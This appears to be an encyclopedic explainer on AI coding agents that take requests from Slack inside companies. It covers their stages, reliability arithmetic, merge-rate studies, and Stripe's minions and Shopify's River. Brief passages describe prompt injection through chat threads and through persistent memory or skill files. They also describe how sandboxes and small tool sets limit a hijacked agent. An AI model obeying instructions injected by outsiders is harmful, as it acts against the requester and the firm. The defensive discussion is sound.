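# AI agents that carry out chat requests from start to finish inside large organisations

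## How a chat request becomes a finished change

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step until it finishes the task or stops. Since 2025 several large companies have let employees hand work to such an agent by mentioning it in a chat channel. The agent reads the conversation, finds the relevant documents and code, writes and tests a change through the company's tools, and posts the result in the channel. The payments company Stripe starts coding agents this way from the chat program Slack. A run is unattended if no person steers the agent between the request and the result. In a single-channel workflow, the request, progress reports, any questions and the result all pass through one channel.

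### From chat commands to agents

Running company systems from a chat room is older than language models. *ChatOps at GitHub* (Newland, 2013) showed how engineers at the code-hosting company upgraded a piece of server software by typing commands to a chat bot named Hubot. One command did a trial run on a single file server and printed what would have changed. The next applied the upgrade to that server, and another drew a graph of its load. An engineer sent the upgrade to every file server only after the automatic tests had run. Everyone in the room saw each command and its output, so nobody had to ask how the upgrade was going. *Meet Hubot*, an introduction to the bot, credits Newland with coining the word ChatOps.

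GitHub still worked like this in December 2021. GitHub's *Using ChatOps to help Actions on-call engineers* (2021) describes how an engineer gives the chatbot Hubot the address of a failed job, and Hubot runs several log searches at once and reports the likely cause. A specialist had to write each of these commands beforehand, so Hubot could only repeat investigations that somebody had already worked out.

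GitHub's Copilot, a language-model tool that appeared in 2021, completed lines or blocks of code while a developer typed. Agents that take on a whole task went from academic prototypes in 2024 to products from every major AI laboratory in 2025, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22 to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted these agents by February 2026.

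OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (October 2025) announced a coding agent that people could tag in a Slack thread. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reported that Slack launched its own product, Slack Code, in August 2026, which gives each coding task a separate channel where colleagues can watch and redirect the agent.

### Nine stages from message to working button

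Suppose a support employee writes in a Slack channel that the export button fails for French customers. Two colleagues reply, one with an error message and the other with a wrong guess that accented letters in customers' names are the cause. The export actually fails because French amounts use a comma as the decimal mark and the export file uses commas to separate columns, so 12,50 is split across two columns. The employee tags the agent and asks for a fix. The work then goes through nine stages: reading the thread, gathering context, opening a task, writing code, testing it, opening a pull request, getting it reviewed, deploying the change, and checking the result in production.

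Reading the thread can expose the agent to instructions from people other than the requester. Anthropic's *Claude Code in Slack*, the manual for one such product, explains that a mention inside a thread gives the agent every message in it, while a mention in the open channel gives it the recent messages there. The agent therefore receives the wrong guess about accents along with the error message, and would also receive anything an outsider had managed to post. Prompt injection is text that tries to make an agent follow a stranger's instructions. Anthropic warns that the agent may follow directions in other people's messages and advises customers to use it only in conversations they trust.

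A chat thread seldom contains enough information to fix the problem, so the agent gathers context. It has to pick the right repository (the store of a program's code and its history), then find the code behind the button, earlier reports of the fault and the server logs. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the context and passes on the model's tool calls. It often passes these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling tools and data sources over a network.

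The account an agent uses determines what it can open. Under Anthropic's manual, each session belongs to the person who made the request and can reach only the repositories that person has connected. Alternatively, the agent can have its own accounts and permissions, known as an agent identity. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) shows why access matters in practice. It describes a small team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand. The team found that the agent could not use a decision made in a Slack discussion until somebody put it in the repository.

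Opening a task creates a task record, a ticket or session log that stores the request, the state of the work and the agent's actions. Anthropic's product opens a session on the web, posts short status updates in the thread and provides a button that opens the full transcript. Some products create the record before the agent has looked at any code.

The agent writes its code in a sandbox, an isolated, disposable machine with no access to live systems. Robbes and colleagues divide the agent's loop into four steps. The harness sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far. It then checks the reply for tool calls or a statement that the work is complete. It runs the tools, first asking a person's permission if necessary, then adds the results to the conversation and starts again. For the export button, the agent might search for the export function, run an export with French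 settings, read the error, change how the program writes amounts, and run the export again.

The agent tests its code while writing it. It runs the project's existing tests and should add a new one, which in our example is a French export that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Lopopolo's team let the agent start the application, record a video of the fault, fix it and record a second video of the repaired feature. If the agent in our example has believed the colleague's guess, it will write a test full of accented names. That test will pass even on the old code, which is good evidence against the guess, but the agent has to notice it.

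The agent proposes its change in a pull request, which allows for checks and review before the change is merged into the main code. Some agents open the pull request themselves; in Anthropic's Slack product, a person can open it by pressing a button. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each proposed change, whoever wrote it.

A person or another agent may then review the change and either ask for corrections or merge it, which means adding it to the main code. Some changes are merged without any review. An executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that a person still approved every merge and that this might end within a year. On Lopopolo's team, human review was already optional. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests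 in public repositories had no recorded human review.

Merged code doesn't affect French customers until it is deployed to the servers they use. A cautious firm deploys first to a few servers or a few customers, as GitHub's engineers did with one file server, and widens the release if nothing breaks.

The last stage is a check in production, the live system that real customers use. The firm checks whether French exports now succeed and whether the new number format causes problems for anyone who loads the file into an accounting program. If it does, the firm withdraws the change and the work starts over. The two vendors' descriptions of their Slack products stop well before this stage. Anthropic's ends at a pull request, and OpenAI's ends at a link to the completed task, from which the user takes over. The firm's existing release process handles deployment and the production check.

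### The seven interface layers

An interface layer is a component between the chat message and company systems that gives the agent something it needs or limits what it can do. The nine stages draw on seven of them:

- Request surface: the chat thread, ticket or web page where a person asks for work and sees the result.
- Context and tools: the documents, code, logs and programs that the agent can read or operate.
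- Task record: the lasting account of the request, the state of the work and the agent's actions.
- Identity and permissions: the accounts the agent acts under, and what those accounts may open or change.
- Sandbox: the disposable machine that keeps the agent's experiments away from live systems.
- Automatic checks: the tests, builds and other programs that can refuse a change without a person.
- Review and release: the decision to merge, and the steps that bring merged code to customers or take it back.

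### Four meanings of "works"

When a company reports that its agent works, it may mean that the agent finished the task by producing a change that passes the tests and posting a summary in the thread. It may mean that a reviewer accepted the change, or that the change held up in production, with French exports still succeeding a month later and nothing else broken. Or it may mean that the company gained, because the repair was worth more than the computing, the reviewer's time and any later cleanup.

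There can be a wide gap between passing automatic tests and being accepted by a project's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four open-source maintainers judged 296 changes by agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how erratic such decisions are. The gap exists because tests check less than reviewers do, and that is still true. Its size may well have changed, since the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback.

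Maintainers' acceptance of a change doesn't guarantee that it works as claimed, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered less than claimed, and nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

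Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured later repairs instead and found a much lower figure. They followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days each, and 4.5% needed a repair. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times those for human changes. But this method counts a fault only if somebody noticed it, fixed it and merged the fix within the 30 days. It would rarely catch a change that failed to produce its intended speed-up, so 4.5% is closer to a lower bound than to the actual failure rate.

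The evidence for the fourth meaning mostly measures activity. OpenAI reported that its engineers, nearly all of whom used Codex, merged 70% more pull requests each week. Cognition told Nuñez that its own merged pull requests had risen tenfold in a few months while headcount rose about 40%. Both companies sell coding agents, and neither number measures the value of the extra changes. Surveys about time saved may also be unreliable. Robbes and colleagues recall an early experiment in which developers with an AI coding tool believed they had become 20% faster but had actually become 19% slower. That tool was far weaker than current agents, and the developers used it interactively, so the result is weak evidence about speed today.

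### What the usual figures measure

Merge rate is the share of an agent's pull requests that reviewers accept into the main code. The dataset in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) contains 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 6,774 were merged, a rate of 61%. This rate excludes pull requests that are still open.

The other 39% includes more than the agents' errors. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Many of the rest were abandoned by reviewers or duplicated other work, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Reviewers are also inconsistent. When METR showed its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted 68%. For performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found that acceptance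 rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, while tests and measurements made no detectable difference. Merge rate does show whether reviewers are willing to accept an agent's work. It is most useful within one company over time, and only if the company has not loosened its review.

The share of merged pull requests that come from agents measures how much of the volume of changes they handle. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 pull requests a week, 300 of them from agents. If the agents then add 400 one-line updates, their share rises from 30% to 50%, but customers may notice nothing. The share also combines changes that agents made unattended with changes that a person steered for an hour.

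An intervention is a correction or instruction from a person after the agent has started. A falling intervention rate can mean that the agent has become more competent, but it is ambiguous without a success rate, because people may have stopped watching and an unattended run has no interventions whether it goes well or badly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both measures for its own staff. Interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Not every interruption was a complaint. Anthropic attributed 32% of interruptions to missing context or corrections, and 7% to users who already had enough help to continue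 alone.

### The arithmetic of nine stages

If each of the nine stages has a 95% chance of success and a failure at any stage spoils the result, the chance that a request succeeds is 0.95⁹, or 63%. More than a third of requests would fail, even though each stage looks dependable.

If each of the nine stages also has a check that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry, again with a 95% chance of success, a stage can succeed on the first attempt (0.95) or on a retry after a caught failure (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038). Each stage then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance that all nine succeed is 0.988⁹, or about 90%. The remaining 1.2% of cases at each stage consists of 1 percentage point of errors that the check misses and 0.2 points of failed retries. Roughly five out of six failed requests would therefore come back to the channel looking finished.

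Everything hangs on that 80%. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the general formula for a stage with an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the stage's success rate without the check, c is the share of errors the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors the agent then repairs. The check also wrongly flags a share f of correct work, and the "correction" breaks something in a share b of those false alarms. The example above has c = 0.80, r = 0.95 and no false alarms. When Dastidar's company, Leni, measured the checker in its own spreadsheet product, c was only about 0.20 and r about 0.75.

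| Check at each stage | One stage | All nine stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 63% |
| Catches 80%, one retry at 95% | 98.8% | about 90% |
| Catch and repair rates that Dastidar measured | 95.75% | about 68% |

With a check that weak, false alarms could easily cancel the gain. If it flagged 5% of correct work and one correction in six did damage, the nine stages would do slightly worse than with no check. Leni's test showed no such damage, but it covered only spreadsheets, and a firm that plans on 80% should have measured the damage in its own work.

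All of these calculations assume that success at one stage tells us nothing about success at the next, and that each stage does as well in the chain as it does alone. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this: the components of such a workflow share models, data and infrastructure. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same multiplication to a success rate measured in clinical software, where 97.08% per call would give about 74% over ten calls. It notes that shared outages could make the true figure lower and retries could make it higher.

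*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) set agents chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when they were set individually. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the test of a whole chain does not recheck every step. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in one of the simulated systems tends to succeed at the later ones too.

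*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But positive correlation alone should usually raise the chance that every stage succeeds. If two stages each fail 5% of the time and their failures always coincide, both succeed 95% of the time, compared with 90.25% if the stages are independent. A likelier explanation is that later stages do worse in the chain than they do alone because earlier stages pass them faulty input. A small pilot in *Planner-as-Router* (2026) is consistent with this, with 27.8% success where independence predicted 43.1%, though the paper notes that the comparison is confounded.

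The theory about accented names is an inherited error of this kind. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These results cast doubt on the arithmetic's assumption that a retry has a fresh 95% chance of success. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs; in 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. An independent judge who read the neglected evidence would have helped more often. For the export button, that judge would be a person or another agent who sees that the accented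 names exported correctly on the old code.

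## Stripe: unattended coding agents started from Slack

Stripe calls its coding agents minions. An engineer writes a request in Slack, and a minion works on it alone until it has a code change ready for review. The fullest description is Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part article by Alistair Gray, an engineer on the team that builds the company's internal tools. The parts appeared on 9 and 19 February 2026, according to *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a compilation of public sources by the software vendor Port.

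Stripe's code is hard for language models to work with. It runs to hundreds of millions of lines, and much of it uses in-house libraries that weren't in the models' training data. It also handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year, under obligations to banks and regulators. Stripe's engineers already had Cursor and Claude Code, commercial coding tools that work under an engineer's direction. The company built minions for tasks that don't need that attention, so one engineer can run several at once. Engineers on call, for instance, use them to fix small faults in parallel.

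### From a Slack message to a pull request

An engineer usually starts a minion by tagging Stripe's Slack app in the thread where colleagues are discussing a change, and the minion receives the whole thread. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski made an even shorter request by reacting to a message with an emoji that stood for a particular repository. The agent's prompt was "Implement this task completely", followed by the message.

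Engineers can also start minions from a command line, a web page, or the internal applications where they manage documentation, tickets and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on or off). When CI detects a flaky test (one that passes and fails unpredictably), Stripe's software opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test.

Before the agent starts, ordinary code fetches the contents of links in the thread that look useful. A thread about the broken export button might link to a bug report that contains the faulty file. The agent would then have the report from the start, even if it would not have opened the link itself.

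Each minion runs on a devbox, the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use for programming. Minions cannot overwrite each other's files because each has its own devbox. A devbox is ready within 10 seconds because Stripe keeps a pool of them running, with the repositories already copied and the supporting services started.

The agent loop runs on Stripe's modified copy of goose, an open-source coding agent from the payments company Block. The agent searches the code, reads documentation, edits files and runs programs. Stripe attaches nearly all of its rules for agents to particular directories or file types, and the agent picks them up as it works. Loading every rule at the start would fill the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) before the agent began the task. Engineers can follow the agent's actions on a web page, during the run or afterwards.

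After the agent writes its change, a hard-coded step runs a selection of linters, programs that scan code for style errors and common mistakes. This takes less than five seconds. The agent corrects the problems they find before its branch, a separate copy of the code, goes to CI.

Some of Stripe's tests have automatic fixes, which the software applies when those tests fail. Any other failures go back to the agent for one more attempt, and then CI runs a second and final time. The branch then returns to the engineer, whether or not it passes. Stripe therefore explains what happens to runs that fail twice, which Port lists as a gap in the public record, but it doesn't say how many there are.

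A finished run produces a pull request in Stripe's standard format. The engineer who requested the work reads it first and can send the minion further instructions. If the code looks good, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it, so two people have normally looked at a change before it is merged. According to Vo, product managers and designers can also start runs. That safeguard is weaker for their requests, because someone who can't read the code can't do the first check and the reviewer has to catch everything.

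### Why two rounds of CI

Stripe limits the rounds because each one takes time, computing and model usage, and because it sees diminishing returns. Stripe has not published its pass rates, but suppose that 70 of 100 runs pass the first round and that the agent can repair half of the remaining failures in each later round. A second round then fixes 15 runs, a third 7 or 8, and a fourth about 4. The real returns probably fall faster, since an agent that has misunderstood the task tends to fail again for the same reason.

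Port interprets the limit as a response to pressure on Stripe's test machines, but the public numbers support this only modestly. Stripe reported around 50,000 builds a week in an April 2026 article on its testing system. If 1,300 merged minion changes a week each used both rounds, they would account for about 5% of those builds. Runs that never led to a merge would add to this, but nobody outside Stripe knows by how much.

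A round of CI also runs only some of Stripe's more than three million tests. Most of Stripe's server code is in Ruby, and running the Ruby tests alone one after another would take four months. The testing system therefore records which files each test opens. When somebody changes a file, it runs the tests that opened that file before, tests that failed last time, and a few that always run. An average build runs about 5% of the Ruby tests, and at least half of all builds run less than 0.5%. This is a sensible way to find the existing tests that a change could break, but it can't help with behaviour that no test covers, which is where Qi and colleagues found many of the unnoticed changes in agents' code.

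### Blueprints: fixed steps around the agent

Stripe controls the order of a run with what it calls a blueprint, a program in which some steps are fixed code and others are agent loops. "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures" are agent steps, in which the model decides what to do. "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" involve no model at all. A complete run looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
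|---|---|
| Fetch the material behind links in the thread | Fixed code |
| Find the relevant code and write the change | Agent |
| Run selected linters | Fixed code |
| Push the branch, run CI, apply automatic repairs | Fixed code |
| Repair the remaining test failures, once | Agent |
| Push again and run CI a second time | Fixed code |
| Read the result and open the pull request | Engineer who asked |
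| Review the pull request | A second engineer |

According to Stripe, the fixed steps save the cost of asking a model to make decisions that an engineer could make in advance, such as always running the linters at the end. They also give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, and Stripe finds that these small gains compound over a whole run. A blueprint can also narrow each agent step by giving it only the tools and the part of the conversation it needs.

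In the nine-stage example, where each stage succeeds 95% of the time, all nine succeed in 63% of runs. If fixed code handled three of the stages and never failed, the other six would all succeed in 74% of runs. The actual gain is probably smaller, because a capable agent seldom gets a step like pushing a branch wrong. An agent may still occasionally skip a step, though, and with more than a thousand runs a week, that would happen every week. Stripe has published no comparison of minions with and without blueprints, so the claim about reliability rests on its engineers' experience.

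Fixed steps guarantee only that a check runs. A minion that based its fix on the wrong guess about accented names could pass the linters and CI and still send the engineer a pull request that left the export button broken.

Teams at Stripe also write their own blueprints. Some use them for migrations that need the same kind of change all over the code, but with too much variation between cases for a simple script. In *Stripe Minions*, a conference talk from May, Gray (2026) showed a minion taking on one such migration from a ticket.

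### Nearly 500 tools, of which each agent gets a few

Minions reach tickets, internal documentation and the results of earlier builds through MCP. Many of Stripe's hundreds of different agents need the same connections, so the company built one central MCP server called Toolshed. When an engineer adds a tool there, every agent in the company can use it. Toolshed had more than 400 tools according to the first part of Gray's article, and nearly 500 according to the second, published ten days later. The tools cover Stripe's own systems and the outside software services it uses.

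Stripe deliberately gives each minion a small set of tools by default, and engineers can add more in themed groups. According to Stripe, agents perform best with a short, well-chosen list. One likely reason is that a harness normally gives the model a description of each tool's purpose and inputs, which takes up space. If each description took 200 tokens (words or parts of words), 500 of them would take up 100,000 tokens before the agent had read any code. A long list also contains more similar tools, so the agent is more likely to choose the wrong one. An agent compromised by a prompt injection can also do less harm with ten tools than with 500, although Stripe's stated reason is performance. Stripe has not disclosed the size of the default set or any tests comparing sets of different sizes.

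### Isolation in place of permission prompts

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop usually asks before it runs a risky command, because the engineer's files and passwords are within its reach. During an unattended run there is nobody to answer. Stripe's minions therefore run every command without asking, and the company relies on the devbox to contain the damage. Devboxes belong to Stripe's testing environment. They hold no real customer data and have no access to live services, and they can't connect freely to the internet. A minion that deletes every file it can find has ruined one disposable machine. (Stripe runs the agent on that machine, whereas Shopify keeps the agent loop and the sandbox apart.)

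The devbox can't contain the effects of Toolshed calls, because they happen in other systems. Stripe has separate controls to stop minions from using tools destructively, but it doesn't explain what counts as destructive, or whether closing somebody else's ticket would. Stripe's head of AI security, Bullen (2026), argues in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* that no defence stops prompt injection with certainty and that a firm should limit what a hijacked agent can do.

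These protections apply only while the minion is working. Once engineers merge and deploy the change, the new code runs on live systems with all the access of the program it belongs to. While a minion worked on the French export, the devbox would keep it away from customers' records, but after deployment a mistake in the new number format would reach everyone who used the button. A mistake in code that moves money could do far more harm.

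At that point Stripe relies on the same safeguards it uses for everyone's code. Besides tests and human review, Vo lists automated checks that imitate a customer's actions from start to finish, and blue-green deployment, which keeps the old version available so that engineers can switch back to it. Switching back doesn't recall payments that the faulty version has already sent.

Isolation also makes some tasks harder. A minion can't open the French customer's export, so it would depend on the error message in the thread and on invented test data. It also can't see whether the repair worked for customers, because its run ends at a pull request and never reaches production. Even before the merge, it may not be able to check its changes in a web browser, which the outline of Gray's talk in May listed among future plans. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI already had an agent that recorded videos of the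 features it repaired.

### Does infrastructure for people also serve agents?

Gray's main explanation for the success of minions is that "what's good for humans is good for agents". Stripe built devboxes years before coding agents existed, because its engineers wanted to work on several tasks at once without interference and to experiment without endangering live systems. Agents turned out to need the same things. Stripe had also worked to show engineers their errors within a second or so, instead of after a full round of CI, and the same quick checks now help minions avoid wasted CI rounds. Minions also read the same rule files as the tools that engineers steer by hand.

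Much of this argument is convincing. A company that wanted to copy minions would probably find it easier to copy goose than to build the fast machines and millions of tests. But Stripe also had to build a lot specifically for agents, including blueprints and Toolshed, and its public documentation is a counterexample. In the Stripe keynote *Advancing developer craft*, Bu and Rajpurkar explained that the company had designed those pages for human readers and then had to offer them as plain text, because the page layout wasted space in an agent's context window.

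The argument also rests on a single company that already had excellent infrastructure. Nobody has compared it with a similar firm that gave the same agents slow machines and patchy tests, so the size of the effect is unknown. Experienced reviewers are one part of the infrastructure that clearly doesn't scale like the rest, because Stripe can't add them in seconds as it can devboxes.

### A tenth of the AI-assisted pull requests

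Stripe reported over 1,000 merged minion pull requests a week on 9 February 2026 and over 1,300 on 19 February. Bu gave a figure of "over 1,000" a week in the keynote, which took place after March. The outline of Gray's talk on 6 May refers to "thousands of agent-written PRs a week", which may include agents other than minions. These figures are too imprecise to show whether minions' output grew after February.

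The count covers merged pull requests that contain no code written by a person, which is not quite the same as unattended work. A pull request still counts if an engineer reads the minion's first attempt and sends it back with instructions, but not if the engineer fixes the last few lines by hand. Stripe still considers such incomplete runs an excellent starting point.

Bu also reported that Stripe's staff created over 57,000 pull requests with AI assistance in March, 140% more than three months earlier. At 1,300 merged pull requests a week, minions would have contributed about 5,800 that month, roughly a tenth of the total. This share is rough because the total counts all pull requests created, whether or not they were merged. If reviewers accepted only 61% of minions' pull requests, the rate for agents in popular GitHub projects, minions would have created about 9,400, or a sixth of the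 total. The 57,000 may also exclude minions' pull requests, but adding them would lower minions' share only from 10% to 9%.

So even at a company with an unusually good system for unattended work, engineers stayed involved in writing most AI-assisted changes and could correct the agent along the way. That doesn't mean they typed most of the code, because "AI assistance" can describe anything from a single completed line to a change that Claude Code wrote almost entirely under an engineer's direction.

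The tasks Stripe's engineers handed over whole seem to be small and easy to specify. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that engineers get the best results with configuration changes, upgrades to third-party packages and minor code cleanup. In the keynote, Bu asked a minion to remove a "public preview" label from a documentation page. The minion had the change ready before the keynote ended, but Bu still had to get it merged. The Slack channel on screen showed other engineers using agents to remove old feature flags, and some planning a task with an agent before letting it write code. One sentence in Slack can fully specify a task like removing the label, and a reviewer can check the result at a glance. A new payment feature involves decisions that nobody has made when the work begins, so an engineer has more reason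 to stay involved.

### Missing figures

Stripe has not disclosed how many minion runs its engineers start, so outsiders cannot calculate the merge rate. The company's published information is consistent with 1,300 merged changes a week coming from either 1,500 runs or 5,000. With 1,500 runs, the merge rate would be 87%. With 5,000, it would be 26%, and engineers would be dealing with 3,700 failed or abandoned attempts every week.

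Stripe has also given no figures for defects, for changes that engineers later reversed, or for how the merged work divides between one-line edits and larger changes. In the public repositories that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, 4.5% of agents' changes needed repair within 30 days. At that rate, the 1,300 minion changes merged each week would lead to about 58 repairs. Stripe's tests and reviewers may well keep the rate lower, but its code is harder to work on, and a fault in it can cost a customer money.

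The nearest thing to public evidence about defects concerns AI-assisted code at Stripe in general. In StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, a podcast interview from early 2026, the Stripe engineering manager Will Maier said some colleagues may feel swamped by sloppy pull requests and by bugs they have to clean up. One of Maier's engineers had based an entire pull request on something an AI tool had made up about another team's system. Maier was enthusiastic about the tools and told the story to encourage others to admit such mistakes. Maier also said the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and verifying what the tools produced.

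## Shopify: an agent that works only in public channels

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, says its agent's merge rate rose from 36% to 77% in two months. Stripe has not published this figure for its own agent. Employees use Shopify's agent, River, by mentioning it in a Slack channel. It can read and write code, run tests, open pull requests, query the company's data warehouse and inspect records from live systems. According to an engineering article that Shopify published in late May 2026, about two months after River's launch, sessions lasted a median of 19 minutes and involved a median of 50 tool calls.

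### No direct messages

River works only in channels that every employee can read. If somebody sends it a direct message, it declines and suggests opening a public channel. Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, explained the rule in *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), an internal post that the company later published. Anyone at Shopify can join a session or search and read its transcript. In Lütke's channel, over 100 colleagues follow the work, add context and help with reviews.

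Lütke said in Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, a podcast interview from September 2026, that the rule came late in River's development. Much of Shopify's work happens remotely, and he wanted junior engineers to learn from senior ones again, as they had by sitting near them in the company's offices. In the May post, Lütke describes a support engineer who watched a backend engineer get River to find the right log query and did the same the next day. New hires scroll back through old threads to see how senior people frame a request. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), compares this with the image generator Midjourney, whose users wrote their prompts in public chat channels for its first few years. Willison credits part of Midjourney's early success to that arrangement. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes measurements.

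Working in public also lets colleagues step in during a session. Suppose the support employee asks River to repair the French export button, and an engineer who has dealt with decimal commas before sees the thread. The engineer can correct the theory about accented names before River builds on it. Shopify describes this kind of interruption as part of a thread that goes well, though a colleague with a wrong theory can join just as easily. People therefore take part in many River sessions while they are running, whereas Stripe's minions run unattended.

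### From transcripts to instructions

A language model has no memory of earlier sessions, so Shopify keeps the lessons as text. Employees write skills, which are files of instructions that River loads when a task needs them. After the French export, somebody might record in a skill that amounts can contain decimal commas and that any change to exports needs a test with French settings. Teams can also choose which skills, instructions and parts of the code River loads when somebody uses it in their channel.

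Shopify automates part of this. At night or in other quiet hours, River receives the day's conversations along with questions about what went well, where it struggled, and whether a better skill file would have prevented a mistake. Lütke told Farnam Street that the industry calls this "dreaming". The process revises skill files and produces memory files for particular people and channels, but doesn't change the model. The next session starts with the files for the person who asked and the channel they asked in.

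Employees across the company correct River, according to *Shopify Dot Dev 2026* (2026), a report by the commerce agency Moustache Republic on Shopify's July developer event. This widens what River can learn, since a support employee may know things about French customers that no engineer has written down.

It also lets errors persist. If the overnight review wrongly recorded accented names as the cause of export failures, the note would mislead later sessions long after everyone had forgotten the thread. A prompt injection could persist in the same way. Lütke writes that River's memory also unlearns things, but neither the post nor the engineering article explains who approves the overnight changes.

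### What raised the merge rate?

Lütke attributes the rise from 36% to 77% to people who watched River work, noticed where it got stuck and wrote down the information it lacked. Shopify did not retrain or switch the model. If this explanation is right, a company can more than double the acceptance of an agent's work mainly by editing text files, a cheap method that others could easily copy. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and Shopify has not published the counts behind either percentage.

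Ruling out a new model removes the most obvious alternative explanation for River's improvement. Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer, said in *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, that models had become good enough in December 2025 for the use of AI tools to take off across the company. That jump came before the two months in question, so it may explain why River was useful at all, but not why it then improved.

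The mix of tasks could have changed, since people usually try a new tool on all sorts of things and then settle on what works. Suppose reviewers merge 90% of River's easy changes and 20% of its hard ones. If employees learned which jobs to give River, and the share of easy pull requests rose from 23% to 81%, its merge rate would rise from 36% to 77% without River getting any better. A shift that large in two months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for a good part of the increase.

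Practised users would also write better requests. This is the learning Lütke hoped for, so it counts in favour of public channels rather than the instruction files, and another company would not get it by copying the files.

Shopify also changed River's tools. River used to spend up to 30 minutes at the end of a task working out which tests to run, and sometimes missed some. Shopify trained a machine-learning model to predict the relevant tests from the code change, then gave River a single command that runs them. Lütke told Farnam Street about this change but didn't say when it happened. If it happened within the two months, River's pull requests would have arrived with fewer hidden test failures. By April, Shopify had also built its own AI review tool, in which expensive models take turns criticising a change. Parakhin told Latent Space that code improves a lot when one model criticises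 it and another revises it.

The rise in River's merge rate could also reflect reviewers' trust more than the quality of its code. In the public repositories that Qi and colleagues studied, acceptance of performance fixes rose by about as much once an agent had a track record. Shopify's reviewers also had more to read, because the number of merged pull requests was growing by 30% a month, up from 10%. In September, Lütke complained that employees were sending each other AI-written emails and code that they had not properly read (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). His complaint was about AI use in general, but employees who pass on code without reading it properly may review it just as carelessly.

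If Shopify calculates the merge rate by dividing merged pull requests by all those opened, a new agent's rate starts low because many of its first pull requests are still waiting for review.

Better instructions probably contributed. Agents often go wrong because they lack context, and Shopify's skill files supply it. How much the instructions contributed is unknown, but Shopify could find out by rerunning the old requests, which it still has. It could use the same model for two runs, one with the instructions from the start of the two months and one with those from the end. Reviewers could then judge the results without knowing which instructions produced them.

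The experiment would still not show how much public channels matter. Shopify's software logs every session, so the company could run the overnight review on private sessions too. Only the human part of the process, in which colleagues notice a problem and write down the answer, depends on other people seeing the thread.

### A conversation that outlives its machines

Shopify built a platform called Aquifer to run River and other agents. It separates an agent into three parts:

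- The session is a stored log of everything that has happened so far. The software adds new events at the end and never rewrites old ones.
- The harness reads the log, calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools.
- The sandbox holds the files and a copy of the repository, and runs the agent's commands.

Only the session has to persist. When someone writes to River, Aquifer starts a process that runs the harness, and the process exits when the thread becomes inactive. If an engineer replies the next morning, Aquifer starts a new process, perhaps on a different machine, which reads the same log and continues the session.

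Shopify gives three reasons for running the harness outside the sandbox. A command that deletes every file in the sandbox can't destroy the agent loop. Engineers can replace the model or rewrite the harness without touching the sandbox. And since every decision passes through the harness, they can monitor the agent in one place.

Shopify found support for this design in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 essay about a service that Anthropic sells. Anthropic had first put all three parts in one container (an isolated environment for running software). When a container failed, the session was lost. When a container stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had died. They could only find out by opening the container, which often held a customer's data.

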